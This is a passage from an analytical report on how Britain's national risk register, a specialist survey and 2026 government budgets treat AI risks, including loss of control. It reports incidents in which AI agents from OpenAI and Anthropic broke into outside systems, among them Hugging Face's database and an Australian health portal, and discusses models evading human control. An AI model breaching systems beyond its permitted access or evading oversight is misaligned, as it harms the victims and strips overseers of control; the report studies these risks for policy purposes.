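The best evidence on the effect of budget length comes from within the flood programme. Capital funding for new defences has been set for six years at a time, roughly what large construction projects need, while maintenance funding has been less certain. The National Infrastructure Commission's *Clarity on funding, clear targets crucial to long term flood resilience* notes the auditors' concern that a focus on short-term funding was undermining maintenance targets. Results therefore differed with the terms of funding, even though the hazard, country and agency were the same. However, maintenance is also less visible than construction, so budget length may not be the only cause.

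Hurricane Pam is an even simpler example, because planners had to hold the exercise by September, before they had a plan. Short budget cycles explain much less about Texas, where companies routinely invest in plants that will run for decades. They could have invested in winter protection too if they had thought it would pay.

### Successes that nobody investigates

All these comparisons have a selection problem. Governments hold inquiries after disasters that collect emails, budgets and sworn testimony. If a hospital's generator works during a storm, nobody investigates the decision to buy it. The evidence on Katrina runs to hundreds of pages, while the evidence that English defences protected more than 100,000 properties is one sentence from the responsible department.

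This makes it easy to mistake a common condition for a cause. Suppose inquiries find divided responsibility in 80% of failures. If it is also present in 80% of successes, it does not explain the failures, but researchers who read only inquiry reports would not discover this. The table's ownership row is especially prone to this problem because it has the same answer in every column.

Hindsight also makes warnings look more useful than they were. Officials receive many warnings, and people mostly forget the ones about disasters that never happen. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, the press reported an official worst case of 65,000 British deaths. The final number was just over 450, and Miller recalled a public sense that the government had exaggerated. Officials have to decide how much to spend before they know whether the disaster they were warned about will happen.

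The government added space weather to the 2012 edition of the register because of lessons from the ash cloud, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Solar Events* (2025). If a severe solar storm never comes, nobody will be able to tell from the outcome whether the preparations were adequate, excessive or far too small.

Budgets can also influence the ranking. Miller's committee worried that officials had based the worst-case death rate for pandemic influenza on what the health service could afford to plan for. If planners adjust a scenario to fit the budget, spending will appear to follow the ranking even though the budget came first.

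A fairer test would record the requirement, the budget and the condition of the equipment for every hazard on a register, before anyone knew which would strike. The UK's unpublished check of its response capabilities may contain some of this information.

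## Where AI stands in national risk registers and expert rankings

The British government has put AI on at least three of its risk lists, but AI has no score on the two that are public. A panel of AI specialists has quantified 24 AI risks, and if the government accepted those numbers as they stand, most of the risks would rank alongside a pandemic at the top of the national risk register.

### AI in the British documents

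AI first appeared in the UK's National Risk Register in August 2023. Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023) reported that officials described its effects as "spanning chronic and acute" and gave harmful misinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness as examples. Digital Watch's *UK officially labels AI as chronic risk* reported that they nevertheless classed it as a chronic risk. The Cabinet Office sorted that year's 89 acute risks into nine themes, such as terrorism, cyber and conflict, none of which was AI.

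Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that AI was "barely mentioned" and that ministers didn't know what to do about it. He wanted a sub-committee of the National Security Council to follow the subject. Three years later, as a minister, he updated Parliament on the 2026 register.

The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* of July 2025 has a four-page entry on AI, mostly about the most capable general-purpose models. The entry lists biased decisions, poisoned training data, disinformation, fraud, images of child abuse, lost jobs, lower income tax receipts and rising energy use. It also links AI to two acute risks, because AI might help someone design a biological weapon or run a more sophisticated cyberattack. It doesn't mention loss of control, and the closest it comes is a remark that AI could advance faster than safety measures.

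The entry's examples of mitigation are the AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models), a laboratory for AI security research, and a health service programme that brings together officials, doctors and technology companies. None of these is a response capability, though all may be worthwhile.

### Why AI has a separate assessment

The usual estimates of probability and impact work less well for chronic risks, which are systemic and long-lasting, so officials reviewed the literature, held workshops on possible futures, and mapped how the risks might affect one another.

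This suits the gradual loss of clerical jobs to AI much better than it suits a pathogen designed with AI, because an outbreak of the pathogen would start on a particular day, with a first patient.

The analysis also shows organisations how to write their own scenarios. In its worked example, AI-designed ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) makes attacks more common and more severe, and firms can't find enough skilled defenders to hire. The scenario is plausible and probably a good start to a workshop, but it doesn't specify how many firms lose their systems or for how long, so a hospital couldn't use it to decide how many days of paper records to prepare for.

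The UK Government plans to publish a new edition before the end of this Parliament, which can run until 2029. The current edition predates most of the AI systems that worried ministers by autumn 2026.

### Loss of control

In February 2026, an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied that officials keep all the register's scenarios under review, but he did not say whether the next one would include loss of control. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has its own AI risk register, which includes it.

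The British government has listed loss of control of AI on a departmental risk register rather than the public national one. Outsiders can't tell whether the department scored the scenario, how bad it assumed the event would be, or whether it worked out what responders would need.

The same MP, or another one on the same day, asked how the government coordinates departments' preparations for loss of control of AI. Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the science department. He described the AI Security Institute's research on whether models could evade human control and how inclined they are to misbehave. He also described a fund for research on making AI systems follow their operators' goals. He didn't name a committee, a plan or an exercise. A coordinating body may exist, but the question gave him a fairly easy opportunity to mention it.

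Both activities Narayan described are attempts to understand or prevent the problem. His answer didn't cover preparedness, such as deciding who may order an AI system shut down.

### The July 2026 register

The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* announced seven new risks, including election interference, a large IT failure, and cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. Some of the new cyber scenarios could in theory cause mass casualties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

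AI appears in the announcement as background to the cyberattacks, which the Cabinet Office says it added as AI was rapidly becoming more sophisticated and widespread. In its guide to the register, the UK Government also links AI to cyberattacks, explaining that AI can automate them, which makes them faster and allows less skilled people to launch them. Neither the announcement nor the guide's list of the most significant risks includes an AI system acting outside human direction, though the classified assessment could include that risk.

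AI's effect on the risk scores for cyberattacks is hard to see. According to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*, officials in 2023 plotted cyberattacks as one averaged group, with a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact. The 2026 guide puts cyberattacks in the same likelihood and impact ranges.

That doesn't show that AI made no difference. Defences may have improved too, and officials may have changed which attacks are in the group. The likelihood bands are also wide, with each band's upper limit five times its lower limit. If AI doubled the chance of an attack from 6% to 12%, the score would stay at 4. If risks are spread evenly across a band on a logarithmic scale, a doubling changes the score only about 43% of the time.

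### What follows from chronic status

As a result, AI has no square on the risk matrix, so a minister who checks the matrix for the most urgent risks will see only others, such as pandemics, water cuts and power cuts.

AI may also lack a planning assumption, because chronic risks have no reasonable worst-case scenario. The *Chronic risks analysis* gives no figures in its AI entry for casualties, days without a service or people needing help, so a department has nothing from which to estimate the cost of preparing.

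AI can still affect planning through the acute risks it makes worse, because the owner of each acute risk has to show how AI interacts with it. This could work well for cyberattacks, because the people defending a water company need to know how quickly an attack could spread more than they need to know whether a person or a program wrote the code.

The approach counts AI only where it worsens a listed acute risk, so it can miss loss of control, which isn't necessarily a version of any of them. It also divides AI's effect among the owners of many separate risks. If AI added two percentage points to the yearly chance of each of ten attacks, no single owner would see much change, but the expected number of attacks would rise by 0.2 a year, or one extra attack every five years. Nobody is responsible for adding up the ten changes unless a central team takes on the job.

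### The case for an acute entry

Events in 2026 have made the chronic label look less suitable. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* describes incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems on their own. OpenAI admitted that a combination of its models had got into the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four versions of Anthropic's Claude breached other organisations' systems. Each incident had a victim and a date, so it was acute under the UK's definition, although none came close to the scale of a national emergency.

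The likelihood of a much larger incident is hard to estimate, but officials already score terrorist attacks, which have a similar problem, by judging intent, capability and vulnerability. These correspond quite closely to the tendency, ability and opportunity that Bengio and colleagues consider necessary for loss of control. The AI Security Institute is studying tendency and ability. An official score would be very uncertain, as the scores for attacks already are.

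Choosing the scenario is a bigger problem. An AI system that copies itself onto a few thousand rented computers requires a different response from one that disables a power grid, and officials have no past disaster to help them choose between the two. If officials chose badly, responders could prepare for the wrong event, as they did with influenza. But even a poor scenario would give loss of control a lead department and a panel of outside reviewers, and it isn't clear that it has either now.

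### Warnings outside the register

By autumn 2026, senior people in government were ranking AI much higher in what they said than on the public register. *الاستخبارات البريطانية*, an article in the Saudi newspaper Okaz about a story in *The Times*, reports that the heads of Britain's three main intelligence agencies briefed the Cabinet in October. Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic security service, reportedly told ministers that AI was the most important thing for them to consider. One minister compared it to the early stages of Covid-19 and the 2008 financial crisis, when governments did too little about the warning signs. This is a second-hand account of a private meeting, and the briefing was a roughly annual review of threats, not a reaction to an imminent attack.

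The same month, Narayan promised that the UK would be better prepared for serious incidents involving autonomous AI. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, told ITPro that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. A system for reporting incidents was only under consideration.

In late November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the AI Security Institute believes AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it isn't certain, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He also disclosed that AI tools had helped in an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which had to take some services offline.

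The attack on the department fits the register's approach, because somebody used AI to do something already on the list, but Burnham's larger worry does not. A prime minister can give a problem money and attention without a score, and may do it faster. But pandemic influenza also had ministers' attention, and hospitals still ran short of supplies.

### The American threat assessment

The March 2026 edition of the US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment gives AI a prominent place. According to *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (Kozlowskyj, 2026), the agencies treat AI and quantum computing as central to national security and China as the country's most prominent competitor. They describe AI, along with advanced semiconductors, as a component of national power.

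A high ranking of this kind supports different spending. Kozlowskyj expects the assessment to put pressure on the government to reconsider both the cuts to its research budget and its investment in AI and chip manufacturing. That might help the United States stay ahead of China, but it wouldn't provide a plan for an AI-assisted outbreak. It could also increase some of the dangers on the British lists if faster development leaves less time for testing.

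The White House has also shown little interest in international limits. In September, President Trump dismissed the need for guardrails other than a strong and smart president. Two governments can therefore both put AI near the top of their concerns even if one mainly fears losing control of it and the other mainly fears falling behind.

### The survey of 272 specialists

A 2026 study by Saeri and colleagues is one of the few attempts to rank AI risks against each other with probabilities. It used the Delphi method, which surveys participants in repeated anonymous rounds. The 272 participants came from 37 countries and needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI governance and risk. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds, between September and November 2025.

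Participants estimated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to September 2030. A risk could count as catastrophic because of deaths, financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy.

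Saeri and colleagues report the average probability of catastrophe for 24 AI risks under two scenarios. If organisations and governments continue as they are and add no new AI safeguards, the average is at least 10% for 18 of the risks. If organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks, no risk falls below 5%, and five remain above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

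| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, no new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The table divides loss of control mainly between the rows for misalignment, where AI systems pursue goals that people didn't intend, and dangerous capabilities, which include deception and self-replication. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems.

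The order of the top few risks means very little. The top five have average severity scores between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. When participants chose the three risks that worried them most from the whole list, the most popular choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at only 26.8%.

The improvement from safeguards is also hard to interpret. Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the safeguards only briefly, so one participant may have imagined a few company policies and another a set of new laws. The fall from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks is therefore not an estimate of what any particular budget would achieve.

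### The survey's results on the UK matrix

A 10% chance over five years falls in the UK's 5–25% band, which scores 4 for likelihood and includes the official pandemic scenario. If officials also accepted the panel's description of the risk as "catastrophic" and scored it 5 for impact, it would be in the same square of the risk matrix as the pandemic scenario.

The panel's averages for all 24 AI risks are between 5% and 25%, with or without safeguards. A government that copied them onto its matrix would put all 24 in one square and couldn't use the matrix to choose among them. The matrix also wouldn't show the benefit of safeguards that nearly halved a risk.

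The result changes for deliberate attacks, because UK officials assess those over two years instead of five. If the danger is the same every year, a 10% chance over five years is a 4.1% chance over two, which scores 3. The panel's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks becomes 9.0%, which still scores 4. The 12% with safeguards becomes almost exactly 5%, the boundary between scores of 3 and 4. If the danger grows as AI improves, the chance over the first two years would be lower than these figures.

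### Why the comparison with a pandemic is weak

The panel estimated harm to the world, while the UK register covers harm to the UK and its interests. The UK has a little under 1% of the world's population, so if a million deaths were spread evenly, about 8,000 would be British. That is well above the register's threshold of 1,000 for a catastrophe, but about 1% of the 840,000 deaths in the pandemic scenario. The deaths would probably be concentrated, though, so the UK might have far more than its share or none.

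The panel's financial threshold for catastrophe, a $100 billion loss worldwide, matters even more. The UK produces roughly 3% of the world's output, so its share of that loss would be a little over £2 billion, which rates a 4 rather than a 5 on the UK's scale. Covid-19 led the British government alone to spend £385 billion, several times the panel's worldwide threshold.

The panel's scale also gives financial losses far more weight, relative to deaths, than the UK's does. At the panel's threshold, a million deaths count the same as $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. At the bottom of the UK's top class, the equivalent figure is about £10 million per death. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some AI risks may already cause more damage than that. A participant who added up losses over the whole period could count $20 billion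 a year as a catastrophe by 2030, even if no single disaster occurred.

Another problem is that UK officials score one scenario, while the panel scored whole categories. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers everything from a state's autonomous weapons programme to one person misusing a chatbot. A broad category is always at least as likely to produce a catastrophe as any one scenario within it, so an emergency planner would need to break the category up before using the number.

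The categories also overlap. An AI-assisted biological attack could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because they didn't ask about the combined risk and the catastrophes are probably correlated. They are right, but this means a finance ministry can't learn from the study how likely an AI catastrophe is overall.

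The choice of participants probably pushed the estimates up. The researchers invited 826 people, drawn from their own database and colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them took part. The other 109 participants presumably volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. People who worry more about AI are more likely to volunteer for a survey about its risks, and perhaps also to make a career of studying them. Nobody has yet compared this panel's forecasts with what happened, because the forecast period doesn't end until September 2030.

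Other forecasters have given much lower probabilities, but for a much larger disaster. Saeri and colleagues cite tournaments in which estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, where a catastrophe meant around 800 million deaths. The difference in definitions could explain most of the gap or only part of it. Saeri and colleagues also say their results are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. Research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do.

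Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require action. Britain's experience suggests that a risk of this size does not always lead to full preparedness. The government puts the chance of a pandemic at 5–25%, but England's stockpile was still below target in September 2025.

The figures can still help check whether AI belongs on the matrix at all. If the panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities is ten times too high, the chance is about 2% over five years, which scores 3 for likelihood, one class below the pandemic. If the estimate is a hundred times too high, the chance is about 0.2%, at the boundary between the two lowest classes, and the register already includes risks that unlikely.

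## What governments spend on preparing for AI risks

In October 2026, the British government announced AI security measures worth about £455 million. Only £40 million of that is for responding to AI systems that act on their own. Most of the rest pays for testing AI models, watching for outbreaks and finding weaknesses in software before attackers do. Ministers have moved fairly quickly, but they did not state what requirement the money is supposed to meet, and they gave no dates for most of it.

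### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a government taskforce with an initial £100 million. It received £240 million in the June 2025 spending review settlement, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That is £80 million a year if spread over the settlement's three years of day-to-day budgets, or £60 million a year if spread over its four years of investment budgets.

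HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces an additional £120 million for the Institute but does not specify the period. If the money covers the same years as the earlier settlement, the Institute's budget rises by half. If the Institute must spend it all in one year, that year's budget could be two and a half times the usual amount, followed by a sharp fall. A one-year increase would be much harder to use well because people who can test advanced models have other job offers.

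The money mostly pays for knowledge, since the Institute tests new systems and develops technical standards. A test result prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, for example by adding safeguards or delaying a release. The Institute wrote in a letter to the prime minister, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. More testing may therefore reveal problems that nobody yet knows how to fix, which is an argument for also funding preparations for when safeguards fail.

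### The October 2026 Budget

The Chancellor, John Healey, announced most of the AI package on 24 October, four days before the Budget. In techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), the technology industry's trade association adds up the main security items to £415 million and describes the AI security and cyber funding as new money. Professional Security (2026) reports a further £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision.)

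| Announced | Measure | Amount | Period | Mainly pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | AI Security Institute | £240m | To 2028–29 or 2029–30 | Testing and research |
| January 2026 | Government Cyber Action Plan | £210m | Phases to April 2029 and later | Prevention and response |
| October 2026 | AI Security Institute, addition | £120m | None given | Testing and research |
| October 2026 | AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m | None given | Detecting outbreaks |
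| October 2026 | Other biosecurity work | £65m | None given | Detection and developing medical countermeasures |
| October 2026 | National Cyber Shield | £60m | "First phase" | Preventing cyberattacks |
| October 2026 | Vulnerability centre | £70m | None given | Preventing cyberattacks |
| October 2026 | National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | None given | Investigation and response |

Of the £455 million announced in October, 36% is for biological threats, 29% for cyber defence, 26% for the Institute and 9% for the agentic unit. The funding for loss of control is the unit's £40 million plus whatever share of the Institute's money goes to work on that risk.

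It is hard to judge how much protection the sums will buy without knowing the period each one covers. Suppose each member of the agentic unit costs £120,000 a year, including equipment (an invented figure). Then £40 million would pay for about 330 people for one year or 110 people for three. A unit of 330 would be large but would soon close, whereas a medium-sized unit of 110 could keep its staff long enough to train them.

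The sums are small relative to the Budget. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) reports a forecast that the government will pay an average of £14 billion a year more in debt interest than it expected in the spring. The £455 million equals about twelve days of that increase.

### The £154 million for cyber defence

Healey's Budget also included £154 million to strengthen cyber defences. The Treasury had not included that figure in its list of AI security measures four days earlier, and Professional Security reports it without a breakdown.

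The National Cyber Shield and the vulnerability centre together cost £130 million. The £154 million could cover those two programmes plus £24 million for something else, perhaps the new cyber training centre in Manchester, for which the Treasury gave no figure. It can't also include the whole of the agentic unit, because the three would add up to £170 million. Alternatively, the £154 million could be entirely separate.

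The Budget has about £480 million for AI security on the first reading and about £610 million on the second. The first seems more likely, because techUK wanted more spending and had little reason to leave out a large new sum, yet its total includes only £130 million for cyber defence. Anyone who adds up every figure in the press coverage could easily count that £130 million twice.

### Biosecurity and the companies' credits

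The new AI Biosecurity Lab will use AI to detect and track biological threats. Early detection can be valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every four days, spotting an outbreak eight days earlier lets the response start with a quarter as many cases. Early detection works equally well against natural diseases and those designed with AI, so the lab would be useful even if fears about AI-assisted weapons are exaggerated.

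But health officials need supplies to respond with, and if gloves take a year to deliver, an early warning won't make them arrive any sooner.

The other £65 million (about $88 million at the January 2026 exchange rate) is for better surveillance and for developing medical countermeasures against priority pathogens. By comparison, the United States plans to spend $150 million over five years on buying one existing anthrax vaccine. The British money could pay for useful early research on several products, but it is unlikely to cover trials, approval and purchase for many of them.

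OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the lab up to £200 million in model credits (prepaid use of their AI systems). The credits' face value is twice the lab's public budget, but the two figures aren't comparable because credits can't pay a virologist or buy a sequencing machine. The credits also presumably cost the companies less than their face value. If providing £1 of use costs a company 40p (another invented figure), the full £200 million would cost £80 million.

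The Treasury presents the credits as a vote of confidence in British expertise. They also let two companies get a government laboratory used to their products, and the lab may have to pay a large sum later if it builds its methods around these models and free access ends. The gift could still be very useful, because it gives the lab access to the best models for this work. But it is private support for a public programme, and counting it as government spending would greatly overstate what taxpayers have committed.

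### Cyber defence

Much of the UK government's cyber money predates the October Budget and isn't specifically for AI. In January 2026, the government published a Government Cyber Action Plan with more than £210 million to protect public services. The science and technology department's *New cyber action plan to tackle threats and strengthen public services* says that a new Government Cyber Unit will coordinate the work and that departments must have robust arrangements for responding to incidents. In April, ministers announced £90 million of new cyber funding, according to the *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*.

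The October programmes use AI for defence. The National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, the vulnerability centre in the table, will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. The National Cyber Shield will use AI agents to defend networks, and £25 million of its £60 million is for a challenge fund to support British companies. Stan (2026) points out in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* that the Treasury did not say when the tools will be in use or how far they will act without human oversight. The government should answer the oversight question before the shield goes live, because an agent that can disconnect an infected machine within seconds could mistakenly disconnect a healthy one in a hospital.

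Finding flaws is easier than fixing them. AI minister Kanishka Narayan told the BBC that AI tools had found 500 previously unknown flaws in parts of the public sector. Two pilot projects have helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems, according to Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents*. If, for example, a tool found 500 flaws a month and staff could fix only 300, the backlog of unrepaired flaws would grow by 200 a month, and attackers with similar tools might find the same ones. Galbraith (2026) writes in *UK’s £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem* that the programmes' success depends on execution as well as technology.

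Fixing ordinary security weaknesses may also deserve more of the money. The government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed 337 incidents in its 2026 annual report. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026) summarises the NCSC's findings that most successful attacks still exploited familiar weaknesses and that the attackers known to have used AI did not gain any new type of attack from it. Some intruders linked to foreign states got in through flaws that already had a fix available.

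One scheme aimed at those basics is far smaller. techUK's *Government launches package to support SMEs with cyber resilience* (2026) describes a £9.4 million package for small and medium-sized firms. Of this, £2.4 million pays for a 75% discount on a basic security certificate until March 2027 or until the money runs out. If the average discount were £300 (a figure invented for illustration), the fund would help 8,000 firms, a very small share of the country's millions of small businesses. The other £7 million is for suppliers to larger companies that have signed a security pledge, and lasts until March 2029.

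The evidence may be changing. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Some of the increase could come from people looking harder for AI after weeks of alarming news. But more frequent attacks of familiar kinds would still be a serious problem, because the same defenders would have less time for each one.

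The NCSC has also warned that Britain should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure in the next two years, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026), which means by about November 2028. The January plan's building phase ends in April 2027 and two years of expansion follow, according to Help Net Security's *UK announces grand plan to secure online public services* (2026), so the government would still be expanding its new defences in November 2028. The plan covers public services and the warning was about infrastructure, but the two overlap. The October programmes have no public timetable that would show whether infrastructure will be ready sooner.

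### The United States and the European Union

The American and European counterparts of the Institute started on a smaller scale. In March 2024, Congress provided up to $10 million for the body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models and works on standards. The same year, the European Commission planned to employ more than 140 people in its AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI. Both figures date from when the bodies were starting up, so they are a poor guide to spending in 2026.

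A regulator's budget is also a poor measure of the protection it provides. If the AI Office requires a company to test its models, the company pays for the tests. Britain's Institute depends mainly on companies' cooperation and does much of the testing itself, so it would need a bigger budget than the AI Office for the same amount of testing.

Some useful preparation needs very little public money. President Trump's AI task force has discussed how to get critical sectors to report AI-powered cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). A report from one power company could help another block the same attack. But as of November 2026, the US law that supports this kind of information-sharing was due to expire in December. If Congress let it lapse, companies might share less despite the task force's efforts, and government budgets would not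 show the change.

### Ranking, incidents or industrial policy

In Britain, spending on AI mostly came before the entries in the risk register, which suggests that the register did not drive the spending.

| Date | Entry, discovery or incident | Money |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | | £100m for the taskforce that became the Institute |
| August 2023 | AI first appears in the National Risk Register | |
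| June 2025 | | £240m for the Institute |
| July 2025 | First *Chronic risks analysis* includes AI | |
| January 2026 | | £210m cyber plan |
| April 2026 | Anthropic reveals Claude Mythos | £90m for cyber security |
| July 2026 | Seven new register entries; OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | |
| September 2026 | An OpenAI agent's attack on an Australian health site becomes public | |
| 22 October 2026 | Websites shut down over flaws in PHP | |
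| 24–28 October 2026 | | October Budget package |

The taskforce received its first funding four months before AI appeared in the register, and the Institute received its £240 million a month before the first published analysis of AI as a chronic risk. An unpublished assessment could have influenced both funding decisions. But AI has no public score, so the ranking can't explain the size of the Institute's funding.

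The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports Britain's October funding package alongside the security incidents during tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, an OpenAI model's hacking of an Australian government website with health statistics (the Medicare portal), and the flaws that AI models found in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Governments and companies took sites offline on 22 October while they dealt with the flaws.

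That was two days before the Treasury published its package. Officials are unlikely to have designed and costed a £70 million vulnerability centre in that time, though they could have rewritten the press release. The Cyber Shield is older still and predates the Hugging Face attack in July. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) traces its announcement to May. SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026) reports that the head of GCHQ, the intelligence agency to which the NCSC belongs, said that month that her staff had spent the past few months on a blueprint for a national defence using AI agents.

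The incidents also don't explain the biggest item, the £165 million for biosecurity. It followed a summer of computer break-ins, none of which involved a pathogen. They explain the £40 million agentic unit much better, because it is meant to deal with incidents like those at Hugging Face and in Australia. The unit was missing from the Treasury's list of 24 October. Ministers may have added it late, or Healey may have been saving the announcement for Budget day.

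Much of the earlier spending served industrial policy. The £240 million for the Institute was 12% of a £2 billion settlement for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which also included up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to invest in British companies. In October 2026, security made up £415 million, or nearly 60%, of a package that techUK puts at more than £700 million. The comparison is rough because the earlier settlement also paid for a large expansion of computing power, but the difference is large enough to suggest that priorities had changed.

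Some of the security spending also has industrial aims. British companies can compete for two-fifths of the Cyber Shield's budget, and Narayan defended the package by arguing that the country shouldn't rely entirely on foreign technology. Buying from domestic suppliers isn't necessarily wasteful, since they may be more dependable in a crisis. But a fund meant to develop British companies may buy a different product from one whose only aim is to protect a power station by next winter.

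Test results from new models are another plausible cause. In the April speech, the security minister cited Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems. The finding was only weeks old, so it can't have been the original reason for the £90 million, but it gave ministers a strong reason to pay for automated defences over the following months. The design of the October cyber programmes is consistent with this explanation, since they use AI to find and block the attacks that AI makes easier.

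A ministerial statement published by UK Parliament links the new cyber unit in the January cyber plan to recommendations from the National Audit Office and a parliamentary committee. City AM's *Labour pencils £210m cyber plan to curb escalating attacks* reports that the plan followed the 2025 attacks on M&S, the Co-op and Jaguar Land Rover, the last of which caused £1.9 billion of disruption. Those attacks hit private companies, but most of the plan's money protects public services.

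Public opinion may have made this spending easier to announce. In a YouGov poll reported in The National's *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair* (2026), a third of British respondents named AI as one of the three most likely causes of human extinction, up from 15% a year earlier. Nuclear war and climate change still ranked higher.

The dates suggest that industrial policy and worry about new models had set the direction of spending by May 2026. The incidents probably increased the amounts and may well have led to the creation of the agentic unit. The next spending review will be a better test. If the incidents were the main cause, the funding should be vulnerable to cuts after a quiet year, as it was for other hazards when attention moved on.

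### Emergency powers and response plans

In February 2026, Narayan answered a question about preparations for loss of control without naming a committee, a plan or an exercise. By December, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had announced an AI Cabinet Committee that he will chair, so responsibility for AI is now clearer than it was for volcanic ash or for the buses in New Orleans. The agentic unit also had a budget, and the NCSC and the Institute were helping to develop responses to incidents involving autonomous agents.

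Ministers also have legal powers that predate concern about AI. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, they can make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security. Disruption of energy supplies or communications can count as a threat to welfare, so a severe AI-enabled attack would probably qualify. The regulations can let officials requisition or destroy property, and ministers could plausibly use them to have a British data centre switched off.

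The powers would be of limited use in a loss of control. They would not apply to data centres abroad, where many of the computers that run advanced models are located. Officials would also need to know which machines to switch off, and somebody would have to accept the consequences of disconnecting the hospitals and banks that use the same machines. A minister who has never rehearsed that decision may take too long to make it.

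The government partly accepts the criticism that it is unprepared. According to Qazinform, officials say that serious incidents involving autonomous agents could unfold faster and have a wider impact than existing response mechanisms can handle. They are considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services. City AM reported in January that the bill would require regulated firms to report incidents within 24 hours and maintain tested response plans. Tested plans are much more useful than untested ones, as the continuity plans of 2020 showed. But firms can't report attacks they haven't noticed, and the 24-hour deadline may be too slow for an AI agent that can move between systems in minutes.

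An exercise would be a good way to find such problems. Exercise Pegasus tested the response to a pandemic, and much of that would also apply to an AI-assisted outbreak. An exercise for loss of control would need different participants, including AI developers and cloud companies, and different questions. For example, officials could find out how quickly they can reach someone in the middle of the night at a foreign company who is able to stop a model, and what they would do if that person refused. Such an exercise would be cheap compared with the £40 million for the new unit. The Hurricane Pam exercise cost about $1.5 million, including its follow-up work.

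Two real events in the autumn were partial tests. When the PHP flaws became known, governments took websites offline before attackers could exploit them. The Department for Work and Pensions also took some of its services offline after the cyberattack in late November. Switching a service off is a reasonable way to contain an attack, but people who rely on it lose access, as they would if the attack had succeeded. The measure of readiness would be how many days the department can keep paying benefits without its usual systems, and the government could set a planning assumption for that without knowing anything about the attacker.

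Ministers' replies to the criticism mostly concern prevention. Narayan wants Britain to become one of the hardest countries to attack with AI, and he has told developers not to release systems whose risks they can't adequately control. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree in November 2027 on human control of AI systems, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit, although he accepts that the world can't wait until then to act. Such an agreement might do more good than any British budget if the main AI powers signed it and kept to it, but it would not help much with an attack that came before it took effect.

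Narayan also suggested that people open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience", according to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* in The Week. This precaution is cheap, and probably sensible if the two banks don't depend on the same vulnerable software.

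## How AI companies list catastrophic risks

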